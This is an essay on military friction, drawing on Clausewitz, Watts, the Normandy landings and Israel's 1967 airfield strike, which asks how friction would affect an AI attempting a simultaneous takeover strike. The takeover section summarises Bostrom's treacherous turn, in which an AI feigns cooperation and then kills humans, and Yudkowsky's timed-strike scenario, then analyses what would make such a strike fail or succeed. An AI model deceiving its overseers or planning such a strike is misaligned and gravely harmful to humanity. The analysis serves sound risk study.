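# Execution friction in large coordinated operations, from D-Day to terrorist attacks, and what it implies for AI

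## What friction means, and the question about AI

Friction, in military theory, is everything that makes an operation fall short of its plan. The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) borrowed the word from mechanics, and soldiers still use it for lost orders, broken equipment, bad weather and tired men. The idea also applies outside armies. Any large operation has a coordinator, which is the person, staff or AI that plans it and directs its parts. It also has instruments, which act on the coordinator's orders and can be soldiers, units, aircraft, devices or software agents. Friction accounts for the gap between what the coordinator planned and what the instruments do.

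Execution friction is relevant to AI because some well-known accounts of an AI takeover include an attack that hits everywhere before anyone can react. People have attempted roughly this kind of attack many times on a smaller scale, and friction strongly affected how those attempts turned out.

### Clausewitz's account

In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, Watts (2004) traces the term "friction" to a letter that Clausewitz wrote to his future wife on 29 September 1806, about two weeks before the French destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt. Clausewitz was complaining about his own side. The Prussians had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and his teacher Gerhard von Scharnhorst could not get them to approve anything bold. The term therefore first referred to internal friction, which arises inside one's own force from the many people and machines that make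 it up.

Other theorists of the time hoped to eliminate such troubles through calculation. In 1804, Dietrich von Bülow argued that success depended largely on the angle between two lines drawn from the ends of an army's base to its objective. If the angle was ninety degrees or more, he thought victory was about as certain as anyone could ask. Scharnhorst and Clausewitz thought this described war on paper rather than in practice.

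The fullest statement of the alternative is a short chapter in Clausewitz's unfinished book *On War*, which his widow published after his death. "Everything is very simple in War," he writes, "but the simplest thing is difficult." His first example is a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey easily before night, with post-horses (hired horses, changed at stations along the road). But at the next-to-last station he finds no horses, or bad ones. Then he meets hills and poor roads in the dark, and he is glad to arrive at all and find a miserable room. No single obstacle would have ruined the journey, and nobody was trying to stop him.

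Garard (2023), in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*, retells the story with an airline. The incoming plane is late, the gate changes, maintenance takes a while, and then the airline cancels the flight because the crew has run out of legal working hours. Unlike the original, her version shows that small delays can be harmless for a long time and then cause total failure when they reach a fixed limit.

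Clausewitz's second illustration is a battalion. In theory, its commander is responsible for carrying out the order, and discipline holds the men together so that the battalion turns like a beam on an iron pin. In practice, he says, the battalion is still made up of individual men, and even the least important of them can cause a delay or worse. Danger and exhaustion make this much more likely. Friction in an army occurs wherever one person depends on another, not just at a few bearings that an engineer can oil, as in a machine.

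Because friction is everywhere in war, Clausewitz argues, chance can disrupt any part of an operation. His example is the weather. Fog can hide the enemy, keep a battery from firing at the right moment and stop a report from reaching the general. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one and leave the cavalry stuck in heavy ground. He describes acting in war as movement in a resistant medium, like walking in water. He compares the theorist to a swimming master who teaches strokes on dry land, where they look absurd to anyone who forgets about the water. A strong will can overcome friction, but it wears down the army as well as the obstacles. Above all, the general needs to know that friction exists, so that he doesn't expect more precision than it allows.

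In the next chapter, Clausewitz groups danger, physical effort, information and friction in the narrow sense together as "general friction", and asks whether anything reduces it. He finds that only getting used to war does, and no general can give an army that experience at will. He considers peacetime exercises a weak substitute, though much better than mechanical drill.

### Watts's eight sources and three roots

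Barry Watts, a retired American air force officer who had flown over North Vietnam, first published his study in 1996. At the time some officers and analysts expected sensors and computers to clear away the "fog of war" for whichever side had the better ones. That was an earlier form of the question people now ask about AI, and Watts answered it by working out what friction consists of. He found eight sources in *On War*, some of them outside the chapters on friction:

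- danger, which impairs thought and action
- physical exertion
- uncertain and imperfect information
- resistance within one's own forces, the internal friction of the 1806 letter
- chance events that nobody could readily foresee
- physical and political limits on the use of force
- the unpredictability of an enemy with a will of his own
- a poor fit between the ends of a war and the means

The sixth comes from a section of *On War* headed "War does not consist of a single short blow". Clausewitz asks why real wars never reach the extreme violence that the pure idea of war implies, and part of his answer is that no one can use all their force at once. Watts grants that nuclear missiles loosened this physical limit but does not think they abolished it.

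He then reduces the eight to three root causes. The first is human physical and mental limits. In the ground offensive of the 1991 Gulf War, after about four days of movement and little sleep, American commanders began to lose track of their own units, and orders stopped getting through clearly. Richard Swain, the US Third Army's historian, compared this with a remark that Confederate soldiers in the American Civil War could stand almost anything for four days but tended to crack on the fifth. Proper sleep extends the limit, but Watts doubts that technology does, because he thinks evolution set it.

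The second root is that the information a commander needs is dispersed in space and time. Watts borrows this idea from the economist Friedrich von Hayek, who argued that no central planner could collect what millions of buyers and sellers know, partly because much of that knowledge comes into being only when someone has to choose. Better communications help with dispersal in space, but much less with dispersal in time. In 1991 the coalition wanted to damage Iraq's Republican Guard enough that it could not threaten Iraq's neighbours again. Whether it had succeeded was still disputed two years later. The answer came in October 1994, when Guard units moved towards Kuwait with tanks that had survived the war. No sensor could have settled the question in 1991, because the answer depended on what Iraq would later decide to do.

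Nonlinearity is the third: in some processes small differences grow until they decide the result. The standard toy example is a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

x(n+1) = k · x(n) · (1 − x(n))

For low values of the constant k, the sequence settles down or repeats. Above roughly 3.57, it can become chaotic. If k is 4 and two sequences start at 0.200 and 0.201, after ten steps the first is at about 0.15 and the second at about 0.99. The rule involves no randomness, but it feeds each result back into itself, which turns the small initial difference into a large one.

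Watts's evidence that battles can behave like this is a deliberately simple computer model by James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa at the RAND Corporation. At each step, Blue loses 1/2048 of Red's current number and Red loses 1/512 of Blue's. Either side calls up reinforcements when its strength, or the ratio between the two forces, crosses a set threshold. When Blue starts with 500 troops, there is no single starting strength above which Red always wins and below which it always loses. Red wins some battles with as few as 884 troops and loses others with as many as 1,623, and the winner changes repeatedly in between. When the modellers scheduled reinforcements in advance, regardless of how the battle was going, the reversals generally disappeared.

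Dewar and his colleagues warned against drawing conclusions about real battles from the model. Watts goes further than they did, and he argues here by analogy. Still, the model usefully shows that its unpredictability came from decisions that responded to events. It was much less unpredictable when decisions followed a script.

### Why the difference between the two sides matters

An army can win a war without eliminating its own friction. On the second and third nights of the 1991 air campaign, low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the planned strikes by the F-117, the coalition's most advanced aircraft. By the fourth day of the ground offensive, the American commander did not know where his leading forces were. The coalition still won overwhelmingly, because the Iraqis suffered much more friction. From cases like this, Watts concludes that relative friction, the difference between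 the friction one side suffers and the friction its opponent suffers, matters most to the outcome of combat. He regards trying to drive one's own friction to zero as a distraction.

He suggests two rough ways to gauge the difference. The first is to compare how long each side takes to observe, decide and act. In May 1940 the Germans moved through France so much faster than the Allies could respond that it was like playing chess with two moves to the opponent's one. The second is to compare which workable options each side still has, since even perfect information doesn't help a side that can no longer act on it.

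Watts's best numbers come from air combat. Analysts reconstructed 112 decisive engagements over Southeast Asia between December 1971 and January 1973, and found that 81 per cent of the aircrews shot down either never knew of the attack or learned of it too late to defend themselves. F-15s with a data link that showed each pilot where everyone was and whom his colleagues were targeting beat similar fighters without it by at least four to one. But Watts expected that once both sides had such a link, the advantage would return to whichever crews used it better.

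His argument has a weakness, which he partly admits. No one has a general measure of friction, so after any defeat it is easy to find that the loser had more of it and count that as confirmation. The air combat figures are less open to this problem than the comparisons of whole campaigns, though strictly they measure awareness, not friction.

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist, asked in the margin of his copy of Clausewitz's *On War* why one should not also magnify friction for enemy commanders. Garard replies that friction is a condition of acting in war, not something one side can unleash on the other, but she grants that an adversary can create situations that increase it.

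A more serious objection is that the concept covers too much to be a very precise tool for analysis, since it includes fear, rain, bad intelligence and foolish war aims. Andrew Marshall, who had directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment since 1973, raised this objection in 1995 after reading a draft of the study. Watts answers that Clausewitz needed one broad concept to connect war in the abstract with war as it happens, and that anyone who wants precision can work with the three roots separately. He leaves open whether the roots will prove more useful.

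Saying that friction caused a failure explains nothing. An inquiry can often determine more specifically whether the failure came from exhausted people, from information that nobody had at the time, or from a small fault that grew.

### The strike that leaves no time to respond

A simultaneous strike is an attack whose parts must all take effect before the victims can respond. In Watts's terms, the attacker tries to win on relative friction by leaving the other side no options before it makes its first decision.

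The idea has been part of the argument about AI takeover since at least Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the book's sixth chapter, sets out his takeover scenario in stages. Once an AI has improved itself far beyond human ability, it prepares covertly, making a robust long-term plan and pretending to be nice. It then carries out the plan openly, and one possible first step is killing the humans to remove opposition.

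The most quoted version, which is starker, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) imagines self-replicating machines, too small to notice, that spread around the world and strike on a timer. He writes that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". He presents this scenario as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, not as a forecast of the method it would use.

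His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), relies much less on simultaneity. In its illustrative story about an AI called Sable, the pandemic comes in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that accompany a video retelling. Humanity loses even though time passes between the waves. The book's general argument does not assume any particular method. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains, Yudkowsky and Soares call the details of a defeat a "hard call" and the defeat itself an "easy call", just as people can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human without being able to predict its moves. They extend the point to an AI no cleverer than a moderate human genius, partly because it could run as many copies coordinated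 towards one goal.

The chess comparison leaves out friction, which was Clausewitz's subject. On a chessboard, each piece goes where the player puts it, both players see the whole position, and weather doesn't interfere. Clausewitz thought war most resembled a game of cards, and a far better card player can still lose a single hand. It may still be easy to predict that the AI would win, since a large enough advantage can outweigh a great deal of friction, as it did for the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. But the size of the advantage needed depends on how much friction the AI would meet, and Stockfish's results in chess don't help estimate that.

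Others doubt the conclusion on different grounds. A Lawfare review of the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. AI Impacts points out that defeating humanity would not necessarily mean winning, since an AI that killed everyone at once, starting from something like today's society, would probably doom itself too.

A simultaneous strike appeals to a coordinator because it gives the enemy no chance to respond. Judging by the RAND model, a scripted plan with no exchange of moves might also avoid some of the instability that comes from each side responding to the other. The less obvious drawback is that all the internal friction occurs at once, leaving no time to correct it. If a strike has a hundred parts, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of working on time, all hundred will work together only about 37 per cent of the time.

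A planner can build in slack, meaning spare time, spare instruments or freedom to deviate, to absorb some failures. Spare instruments help only if they don't fail from the same fault as the originals. Spare time is harder to find, because a delay in one part may give the victims the warning that the plan was meant to deny them. No one can rehearse the full operation against the real opponent. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the builders of a dangerous AI have to get its design right on the "first critical try", because a fatal mistake allows no second one. An AI that staked everything on one strike would face the same problem, since it could not try again if the strike failed.

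How reassuring that is depends on how far friction is a human problem. Watts says that human frailties and limits seem enough on their own to make friction impossible to eliminate. All his evidence comes from operations involving people, so he never had to find out whether friction would persist without them. Only the first of his three roots of friction is wholly human. Software does not get frightened or need sleep, but it can lack information that does not exist yet, and a small error can grow in a computer as easily as in an army. The people the operation targets would also still be human, and they would make choices that no plan had foreseen. This leaves the question of what friction remains when the coordinator's instruments are not human.

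## D-Day, 1944

On 6 June 1944, American, British and Canadian troops landed on five beaches along about 60 miles of the Normandy coast to begin freeing north-west Europe from German occupation. By the end of the day, more than 160,000 troops and 6,000 vehicles had crossed the Channel, according to the National Army Museum's *Battle of Normandy*. The landings succeeded even though much of the plan failed. Bombs missed the beach defences, most of one battalion's amphibious tanks sank, boats put men ashore in the wrong places, and aircraft scattered paratroopers across the countryside. Many of these failures began with cloud, waves and currents rather than with tired or frightened men.

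### Choosing the day

The planners needed several natural conditions to coincide, according to *D Day*, a chapter of the US Army's history of the landing at Omaha beach. Ships and airborne troops needed a nearly full moon. The bombers needed an hour of daylight before H-hour, when the first troops would land. The tide at H-hour had to be low enough to expose the obstacles on the beaches, and rising, so that a second high tide would come before dark and help with unloading. Only 21–23 May, 5–7 June and 19–21 June came close to meeting all these conditions. On 8 May, the commanders chose 5 June.

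The attack was only loosely simultaneous, because tides and seabeds differed from beach to beach. In the final schedule, H-hour ranged from 6.30 at Omaha and Utah, the two American beaches, to 7.45 on part of the Canadian beach. Admiral Bertram Ramsay, the naval commander, issued 700 pages of orders to coordinate thousands of ships. The Navy Department Library's *The Operation Begins* describes how he circulated drafts for months so that the final version would not surprise anyone. But so many amendments followed that he froze all plans on 12 May.

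At 4.15 on the morning of 4 June, General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, postponed the invasion by 24 hours because of bad weather. Some convoys were already at sea, and one, with 138 vessels bound for Utah, apparently never received the signal. At nine o'clock it was 25 miles south of the Isle of Wight and still heading for France. An aircraft and destroyers turned it back. According to the Navy Department Library's *The NEPTUNE Assaults*, German radar might otherwise soon have detected it and alerted the defenders. About 250 small craft then had to refuel in Weymouth Bay and set out again the same night, and all but eight or nine kept to the new schedule.

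Forecasters now expected roughly a day of better weather, and Eisenhower chose 6 June. Waiting until the 7th risked a worse sea and fuel shortages, and the next suitable date after that was 19 June. On 17 June the weather for the 19th looked ideal, according to *40-Year Gale*, but a near-gale then blew up from the north-east. Ramsay later judged that the 7th would also have been disastrous. The poor weather on the 6th helped the Allies in one way. It had led the Germans to withdraw their patrol boats to port, and their naval staff later admitted that they had not expected an invasion in such conditions.

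### What failed at Omaha

Omaha was about four miles of sand below steep bluffs. A few valleys, which the Americans called draws, led inland, and German strongpoints guarded them. Later steps in the plan depended on earlier ones. Bombers and naval guns would suppress the defences, tanks would land ahead of the infantry, and each boatload of infantry would attack a particular position. Engineers would blow lanes through the obstacles before the tide covered them, and vehicles would then drive inland through the draws.

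The bombing failed first. Of 446 heavy bombers sent, 329 attacked, dropping more than 13,000 bombs. Cloud forced the crews to aim by instruments. Because this risked hitting the approaching boats, planners had told them to delay their release by up to 30 seconds. The bombs fell between a few hundred yards and three miles inland, so the infantry found no craters on the beach to shelter in. The commanders had accepted a largely wasted bombardment to avoid killing their own men, and the crews made no mistake in the air.

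Most of the landing craft in the first hour came ashore east of their sectors, usually by a few hundred yards and sometimes by a thousand or more. Smoke, dust and mist hid the landmarks, and a strong current ran eastward along the shore. Even a small error could leave a unit facing an unfamiliar stretch of bluff instead of the strongpoint it had rehearsed attacking.

This was a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes many parts of an operation fail together. The current pushed nearly every boat the same way. If each had drifted at random, the errors would have partly cancelled out and most sectors would have received some troops. Easy Red, the longest sector, had only about a hundred infantrymen and four tanks in the first half hour, and one of the tanks was already disabled. Most of the men from four companies landed further east, on Fox, under heavy fire.

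The engineers had half an hour to clear lanes. Half of their 16 teams arrived at least ten minutes late, and only five reached the right sector. Only three of their 16 bulldozers survived long enough to be useful. The rest of the landing force then got in their way. Infantrymen took cover among obstacles that engineers had already wired with explosives, a landing craft crashed into another team's work, and vehicles cut a fuse. The teams blew six complete gaps and three partial ones, but they had lost most of their marking equipment and could mark only one. The engineers suffered 41 per cent casualties that day.

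The tide rose eight feet in the next hour and covered the remaining obstacles, so later craft had few clear lanes. The vehicles that got ashore had no way off the narrowing strip of sand. At about 8.30, a naval beach commander suspended all vehicle landings.

Company A of the 116th Infantry Regiment landed in the right place, opposite the strongpoints of the Vierville draw, but was still out of action within 15 minutes, with casualties of up to two thirds. Only one of the eight infantry companies in the first wave was ready to fight as a unit after crossing the lower beach. The 116th's commander, Colonel Charles Canham, reported that he had lost three quarters of his radios in the landings.

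### The two tank battalions

The amphibious tanks were close to a natural experiment. According to the historian Joseph Balkoski, the American generals wanted 112 tanks on Omaha before any infantry, 64 of them amphibious. These were ordinary Shermans fitted with propellers and a canvas screen that kept them afloat. Two battalions had 32 each and were to land them on neighbouring halves of the beach on the same morning.

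In the eastern half, the 741st Tank Battalion followed the plan and launched its tanks 6,000 yards from shore, 50 minutes before H-hour. Waves broke the struts and tore the canvas, and water flooded the engines. Five of the 32 tanks reached the beach. Two swam in, and a landing craft carried the other three ashore because its damaged ramp had prevented it from launching them at sea.

In the western half, the officers in charge of the craft carrying the 743rd Tank Battalion judged the sea too rough to launch its 32 amphibious tanks, so they took them all to the beach.

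Each battalion also had 16 ordinary tanks, which travelled by landing craft. Including these, 19 of the 741st's 48 tanks reached the beach, and enemy fire soon knocked out three of them. About 40 of the 743rd's 48 landed. Most of its losses were in one company opposite the Vierville draw, where only eight of 16 tanks got ashore and opened fire.

The battalions were not randomly assigned to launch or not, and they faced different strongpoints, but enemy fire cannot explain why tanks sank miles out. The amphibious tanks could work in calmer water. At Utah, where a peninsula gave shelter from the wind, nearly all of them launched and landed successfully, though they were 20 minutes late. The 741st's tanks sank because of the decision to launch them in rough seas, and the 743rd's case shows that people on the spot could see the problem in time.

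The extra tanks' effect on the battle is less clear. The 116th Infantry landed alongside the 743rd and the 16th Infantry alongside the 741st, and each regiment lost about 1,000 men. One of the 116th's battalion commanders thought the tanks had "saved the day", and many units recorded tanks silencing gun positions. The casualty totals can't settle whether he was right, because so much else differed between the two halves of the beach.

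### The scattered paratroopers

The night before the landings, more than 13,000 American paratroopers flew to the Cotentin peninsula, behind Utah Beach. They were to seize river crossings and the causeways that the seaborne troops would need to get over flooded ground.

According to Warren's US Air Force study, *Airborne Operations in World War II, European Theater* (1956), the aircraft flew almost faultlessly as far as the French coast, where they met a bank of cloud less than a thousand feet thick. At least nine of the 20 main formations flew into it and broke up. With a little warning, they could easily have flown over or under it. But no one had sent a weather plane ahead, and radio silence, imposed to hide the operation from the Germans, stopped the leading formations from alerting those behind.

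Warren finds a similar problem with the radar beacons that advance parties had set up near the drop zones. Planners feared that more than about 40 users at a time would overload the system, so they reserved it for flight leaders except in an emergency. At least 150 lost pilots never used their sets. The system did not overload, and field orders for later operations required stragglers to switch on their sets.

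Ten of the 81 aircraft assigned to Drop Zone C found it, according to *The Airborne Assault*, from the Army's history of the Utah landing. Across both airborne divisions, just over a tenth of the men landed on their zones, though more than half landed within two miles. That was still a long way in the dark among Normandy's hedgerows, where moving one mile often took most of a day. When the first boats reached Utah at 6.30, the two divisions had only about 2,600 men near their main objectives.

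Those men improvised. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Cole, for example, landed near Sainte-Mère-Église, unsure where he was, and gathered about 30 men from several units and both divisions. His group grew to about 75 on the march and secured the two northern causeway exits.

The improvisation was clumsier at the southern exits. The battalion responsible for them had landed entirely outside its zone, and neither its regimental commander nor Major General Maxwell Taylor, who commanded the 101st Airborne Division, knew where it was. Each sent a substitute force to the same exit, at Pouppeville. Taylor went with one, which took the village by noon, before the other arrived. Meanwhile the missing battalion had gathered about 200 men on its own, and some of them reached the other southern exit at 1.30 in the afternoon. Sending two forces to Pouppeville was wasteful, but it meant that taking the exit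 did not depend on any one group getting through.

The 82nd Airborne Division had more trouble. It held Sainte-Mère-Église but did not secure the crossings of the river Merderet until 9 June, after a charge across an exposed causeway that caused heavy casualties. The National WWII Museum's *The Airborne Invasion of Normandy* puts American paratroop casualties on D-Day at 2,499 and concludes that the divisions accomplished their missions, which overstates what the 82nd achieved on the first day.

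The scatter also confused the Germans. Reports of parachutists came in from the east coast of the Cotentin, both sides of the river Vire and as far east as Caen, and for several hours commanders could not tell whether a major attack had begun. Six stray paratroopers ambushed and killed the general commanding the German 91st Division as he set out from his headquarters.

*The Airborne Assault* calls the dispersion "not an unmixed evil" because it confused the Germans. Warren objects to treating it as an advantage. Small German units mopped up several hundred isolated men, and the 101st reported that it could not have held out much longer than 24 hours without help from the beaches. He thinks the airborne troops succeeded because barely enough of them were in the right places. His evidence is stronger where the fighting was hardest. He thinks the 82nd's position would have been disastrous without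 one regiment that had landed close together. The Germans' confusion made up for only part of the harm done by the bad drop. The Allies never again dropped paratroopers at night in large numbers during the war.

### What absorbed the failures

By eight in the morning, small groups of American troops were already climbing the bluffs at Omaha, though a German watching from above could reasonably have thought he had won. The plan had been to leave the beach through the draws, but *Assault of the Bluffs*, the next chapter of the Army's Omaha history, describes advances at half a dozen or more points, nearly all of them between the draws, where the defences were thin.

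One of the most important advances began when a navigational error landed Company C of the 116th a thousand yards from its assigned place. Smoke from burning grass hid the company from the German gunners, and it lost only five or six men crossing the sand. Canham and Brigadier General Norman Cota landed nearby and walked up and down behind the sea wall, urging officers to get their men moving. On Easy Red, Lieutenant John Spalding led a single boatload of men up the bluff, turned along the crest and attacked a strongpoint from behind. The strongpoint was largely out of action by mid-morning, just as reinforcements began landing below it. Many of these groups believed they were alone, and with so few working radios, no headquarters could coordinate them.

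Others dropped orders that no longer made sense. An artillery commander who could not land his guns told his men to fight as infantry. Destroyer captains had been told to keep half their ammunition for emergencies. According to a US Navy account, they decided this was an emergency, and most closed to within 800–1,000 yards of the surf. The *Carmick* fired about 1,130 of its 1,500 main-gun shells. For part of the morning its observers had no radio contact with the tanks ashore, so they watched where the tanks' shells burst and aimed at the same spots.

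Some of this flexibility came from preparation. The 16th Infantry equipped its support battalion to assault the defences if necessary, possibly because the regiment's earlier landings in Africa and Sicily had never gone to schedule. By contrast, the 116th's support companies had orders that assumed the first wave would already have broken through. At Utah, the boat crews had trained for the loss of the vessels that guided them. When both guides for one sector dropped out, a guide from the neighbouring sector took over. The troops still landed about 1,000 yards from the intended spot, but the defences where they landed turned out to be weaker. The Utah planners had also recognised that the amphibious tanks might be late, and made no part of the plan depend on when they arrived.

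The number of troops also contributed much to the landing's success. More men kept arriving regardless of what had happened to those before them, and the defenders could not concentrate their fire on so many targets. Five of the eight companies in the 116th Infantry's later waves landed with their boatloads close together and with fairly light losses.

The objective could be met even if many groups failed, because a few breaks in the defences could open the way for everyone behind. If ten groups each have an independent 30 per cent chance of getting off a beach, the chance that all ten succeed is about six in a million, but the chance that at least three do is about 62 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, and the current at Omaha shows how badly the assumption of independence can fail.

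Some parts of the operation had no substitute, and they all succeeded. The fleet crossed without alerting the Germans, minesweepers cleared its channels, and Allied fighters kept German aircraft away from the crowded beaches.

The Allies also benefited from relative friction, since the German command had more trouble than they did. Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the defending army group, was away in Germany. At 1.35 p.m., the German division at Omaha reported that it had thrown the attack back into the sea except at one village. *Advance Inland*, the following chapter of the Omaha history, says that determined counterattacks by a battalion or so that morning might have pushed the fighting back to the beach, but none came. The Americans got up the bluffs by improvising, but a better-informed enemy might have driven them back.

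### Objectives and results

| Aim for the first day | Position at the end of 6 June |
|---|---|
| Land the assault infantry at Omaha | Most of five regiments ashore, about as planned |
| Unload 2,400 tons of supplies at Omaha | Little more than 100 tons |
| Establish a deep beachhead at Omaha | A strip about a mile and a half deep at most |
| Open the causeways behind Utah | Open, with some troops six miles inland |
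| Secure the Merderet crossings | Not secured |
| Seize the Orne crossings north of Caen | Seized by British airborne troops |
| Take Bayeux and Caen | Neither taken, though the British were up to six miles inland |

The American corps at Omaha had lost about 3,000 men killed, wounded or missing, along with 26 artillery pieces and more than 50 tanks. According to *The V Corps Lodgment*, a later chapter in the Army's history of the invasion, the troops had not fully achieved their initial objectives anywhere in the American zone.

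Most of these shortfalls caused short delays. The British entered Bayeux the next morning, and the troops from Omaha spent 7 and 8 June taking ground they were supposed to take on the 6th. Caen was the serious exception, and held out until July.

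## The Israeli air strike of 5 June 1967

Operation Focus (*Moked* in Hebrew), the air strike with which Israel opened the Six-Day War, is probably the best evidence that a simultaneous strike can go nearly to plan. On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli jets bombed airfields across Egypt at almost the same time, and within about three hours they had destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Far fewer things went wrong than in the Normandy landings, which succeeded because the Allies could absorb a great many failures.

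The crisis began when Soviet officials wrongly told Egypt and Syria that Israel had massed ten brigades on the Syrian border, according to *David's Wings* (Borukhovich, 2019), a US Air University thesis. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, mobilised to deter an attack on Syria, but Israel took the mobilisation as preparation for an invasion. Israel had about 200 combat aircraft on four airfields, while Egypt, Syria and Jordan together had more than 650 on 35 airfields.

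### The first three hours

The first bombs fell at 7.45 Israeli time (8.45 in Egypt). Egyptian commanders had expected any attack to come at dawn. By 8.45 the dawn patrols had landed, and most of the pilots were having breakfast. According to the military historian Eric Hammel, four jets hit each of nine airfields at the same moment, and another four hit a tenth a few minutes later. The Israel Defense Forces' own history, *Operation Moked (1967)* (2018), lists 11 targets for the first wave.

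That wave was a series of attacks. Hammel writes that each group of four aircraft had seven minutes over its airfield, enough to bomb the runways and then make two or three passes firing at parked aircraft. Groups arrived ten minutes apart, which left a three-minute gap for navigational errors. The Algemeiner, an American Jewish newspaper, counts 183 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) in the first wave, 173 of them against airfields. Those 173 sorties average about 16 for each of the 11 airfields, or four groups of four.

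The IDF credits the first wave with destroying 197 Egyptian aircraft. A second wave followed. Forces News' *Six Days Of War, Fifty Years Of Continued Insecurity*, which draws on the historian Simon Dunstan, puts the total after 170 minutes at 293, by which time Israel had lost ten aircraft and six pilots. By nightfall the Israelis had also attacked airfields in Jordan, Syria and Iraq, and the totals had reached 416 Arab aircraft destroyed and 26 Israeli aircraft lost. University of Michigan's *Operation Focus* puts Israeli losses at only 19.

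Israel kept almost no aircraft back for its own defence. The usual figure is 12, from the American military writer S.L.A. Marshall. The CIA (1967), answering questions from the Pentagon that August, repeated his figure but thought it quite possible that there had been no real reserve. The aircraft left behind were probably just those that crews could not get ready in time. If the strike had failed, Israeli cities would have had hardly any fighters to protect them.

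Some of the numbers are uncertain. Israel claimed to have destroyed 452 aircraft, and the CIA could count 256, or about 57 per cent of that claim. Adding those shot down in the air brought the share to between 63 and 70 per cent. The agency also had a report that about 100 Egyptian aircraft had been repaired and returned to service by early August, or soon would be. Popular accounts have exaggerated the precision too. Hammel says every bomb went off exactly on cue, which nobody could have checked. *Air Superiority and Airfield Attack* (Blustone and Peak, 1984), a study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, relied on a 1968 interview with the Israeli air commander, Mordechai Hod, to separate fact from what it called "a great deal of fiction". Still, nobody seriously disputes that Israel controlled the air by the end of the day.

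### Why so little went wrong

Each group of aircraft had the fairly simple job of finding an airfield, closing the runways and then shooting at parked aircraft. No group needed another to succeed first, so the others could carry on if one missed, whereas at Omaha the engineers, tanks and infantry all depended on one another.

Only the first attacks had to be simultaneous. Once the runways were out of use, the Egyptian aircraft could not leave, and the Israelis could keep coming back. The CIA found that they seem to have attacked each airfield only until they were satisfied that it was out of action. Repeat attacks made the plan much more tolerant of individual failures. Suppose each group has an independent 90 per cent chance of closing its airfield. The chance that ten groups all succeed at the first attempt is only 35 per cent. If a second group follows at each airfield, the chance that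 all ten are closed rises to 90 per cent, and a third group raises it to 99 per cent. A bank of cloud like the one over Normandy could still have spoiled many attacks at once, but the morning was calm and the mist was lifting.

The repeated attacks depended on Israel's ground crews. Hammel says they could refuel and rearm a jet in eight minutes, and Borukhovich says under ten, with three pilots assigned to each aircraft so that a fresh pilot was always ready. Egyptian crews took hours to do the same. Nasser claimed that American and British aircraft must have joined in and, according to Borukhovich, cited the number of Israeli sorties as evidence.

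The air force had also been preparing for years. Its commander, Ezer Weizman, had a plan by 1962, and Borukhovich describes four versions for different combinations of enemies, from Syria alone to five countries at once. All four had the same basic task. *Not by the Air Force Alone* (Kadish, 2017) quotes the March 1967 order to paralyse the enemy air force by hitting its runways and destroying most of its aircraft on the ground. Squadrons had rehearsed so thoroughly that Hod and the chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, could decide on 4 June to launch the operation and have the pilots briefed at about four the next morning.

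Good intelligence helped the pilots use their few minutes well. The CIA's *Analysis of Israeli Destruction of Arab Air Forces* credits it, along with skilful flying and standard weapons, and finds little support for press stories about secret weapons. The Egyptians' undamaged dummy aircraft are weaker evidence of good intelligence than is popularly thought. Hammel says the pilots left nearly all of them alone because their briefings were so detailed. The CIA also noticed the undamaged dummies, but pointed out that cannon shells that set fuelled aircraft on fire would have had little effect on a dummy.

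The pilots flew in radio silence until the first attacks were over. According to the IDF, they were forbidden to use the radio even if a fault forced them to eject. Radio silence had made the scattering of the paratroopers over Normandy worse, but it did much less harm here because no pilot met anything on the way that the others urgently needed to know about. If the plan had contained a mistake, silence would have made it much harder to correct.

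Finally, one service carried out the whole strike under one commander, which spared it a lot of coordination. Kadish quotes a doctrine that kept all aircraft under central air force control, and says the air force's squadron commanders did not know the army's objectives. Forces News describes a ground battle in which coordination failed. Paratroopers and tank crews, who had hardly trained together, became separated because the tanks moved on too quickly, leaving the paratroopers with too little support. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the ground troops faced an enemy who was alert and fighting back, but it suggests that the air strike went smoothly partly because the air force didn't have to work with other forces.

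### The warnings Egypt did not use

In *The war*, a chapter of his book on Jordan's part in the conflict, Mutawi (2009) records that Jordan warned Egypt three times between 30 May and 4 June to expect an Israeli attack on Egyptian air bases. Egypt replied to the third warning that it expected such an attack and was ready.

At 7 a.m. on 5 June, the Jordanian radar station at Ajloun picked up intense activity over Israel. The Jordanians told General Abdul Munim Riad, the Egyptian officer commanding their front, and he passed the report to Cairo at once. The Egyptian High Command never received it, and the air force got no alert.

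The usual explanation, given by Forces News, is that Egypt had changed its radio codes without telling Jordan, so nobody could read the message. This fits the sequence of events in Mutawi, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the warning failed to arrive.

It is also unclear how much the message would have changed. It would have given the Egyptians at most 45 minutes' warning, which was long enough to get fighters into the air, since dozens of pilots had been sitting in their cockpits before dawn on five minutes' notice. However, Cairo would have learned only that many aircraft were flying over Israel. Hammel says that Israeli jets had flown out over the Mediterranean at the same time every morning for two years, and Egyptian radar operators had stopped taking any notice. Egypt's larger failure was that it did so little with the three earlier warnings, which it received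 and could read. On 5 June the CIA found little sign that anyone had tried to disperse or camouflage the aircraft, some of which stood wingtip to wingtip in the open.

Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, who commanded the Egyptian armed forces, was in the air that morning with the head of the air force, General Sidqi Mahmoud. According to another well-known story, reported by Forces News, the two men did not trust their own anti-aircraft gunners and had ordered them not to fire under any circumstances, so the Israelis flew through a corridor certain to be free of enemy fire.

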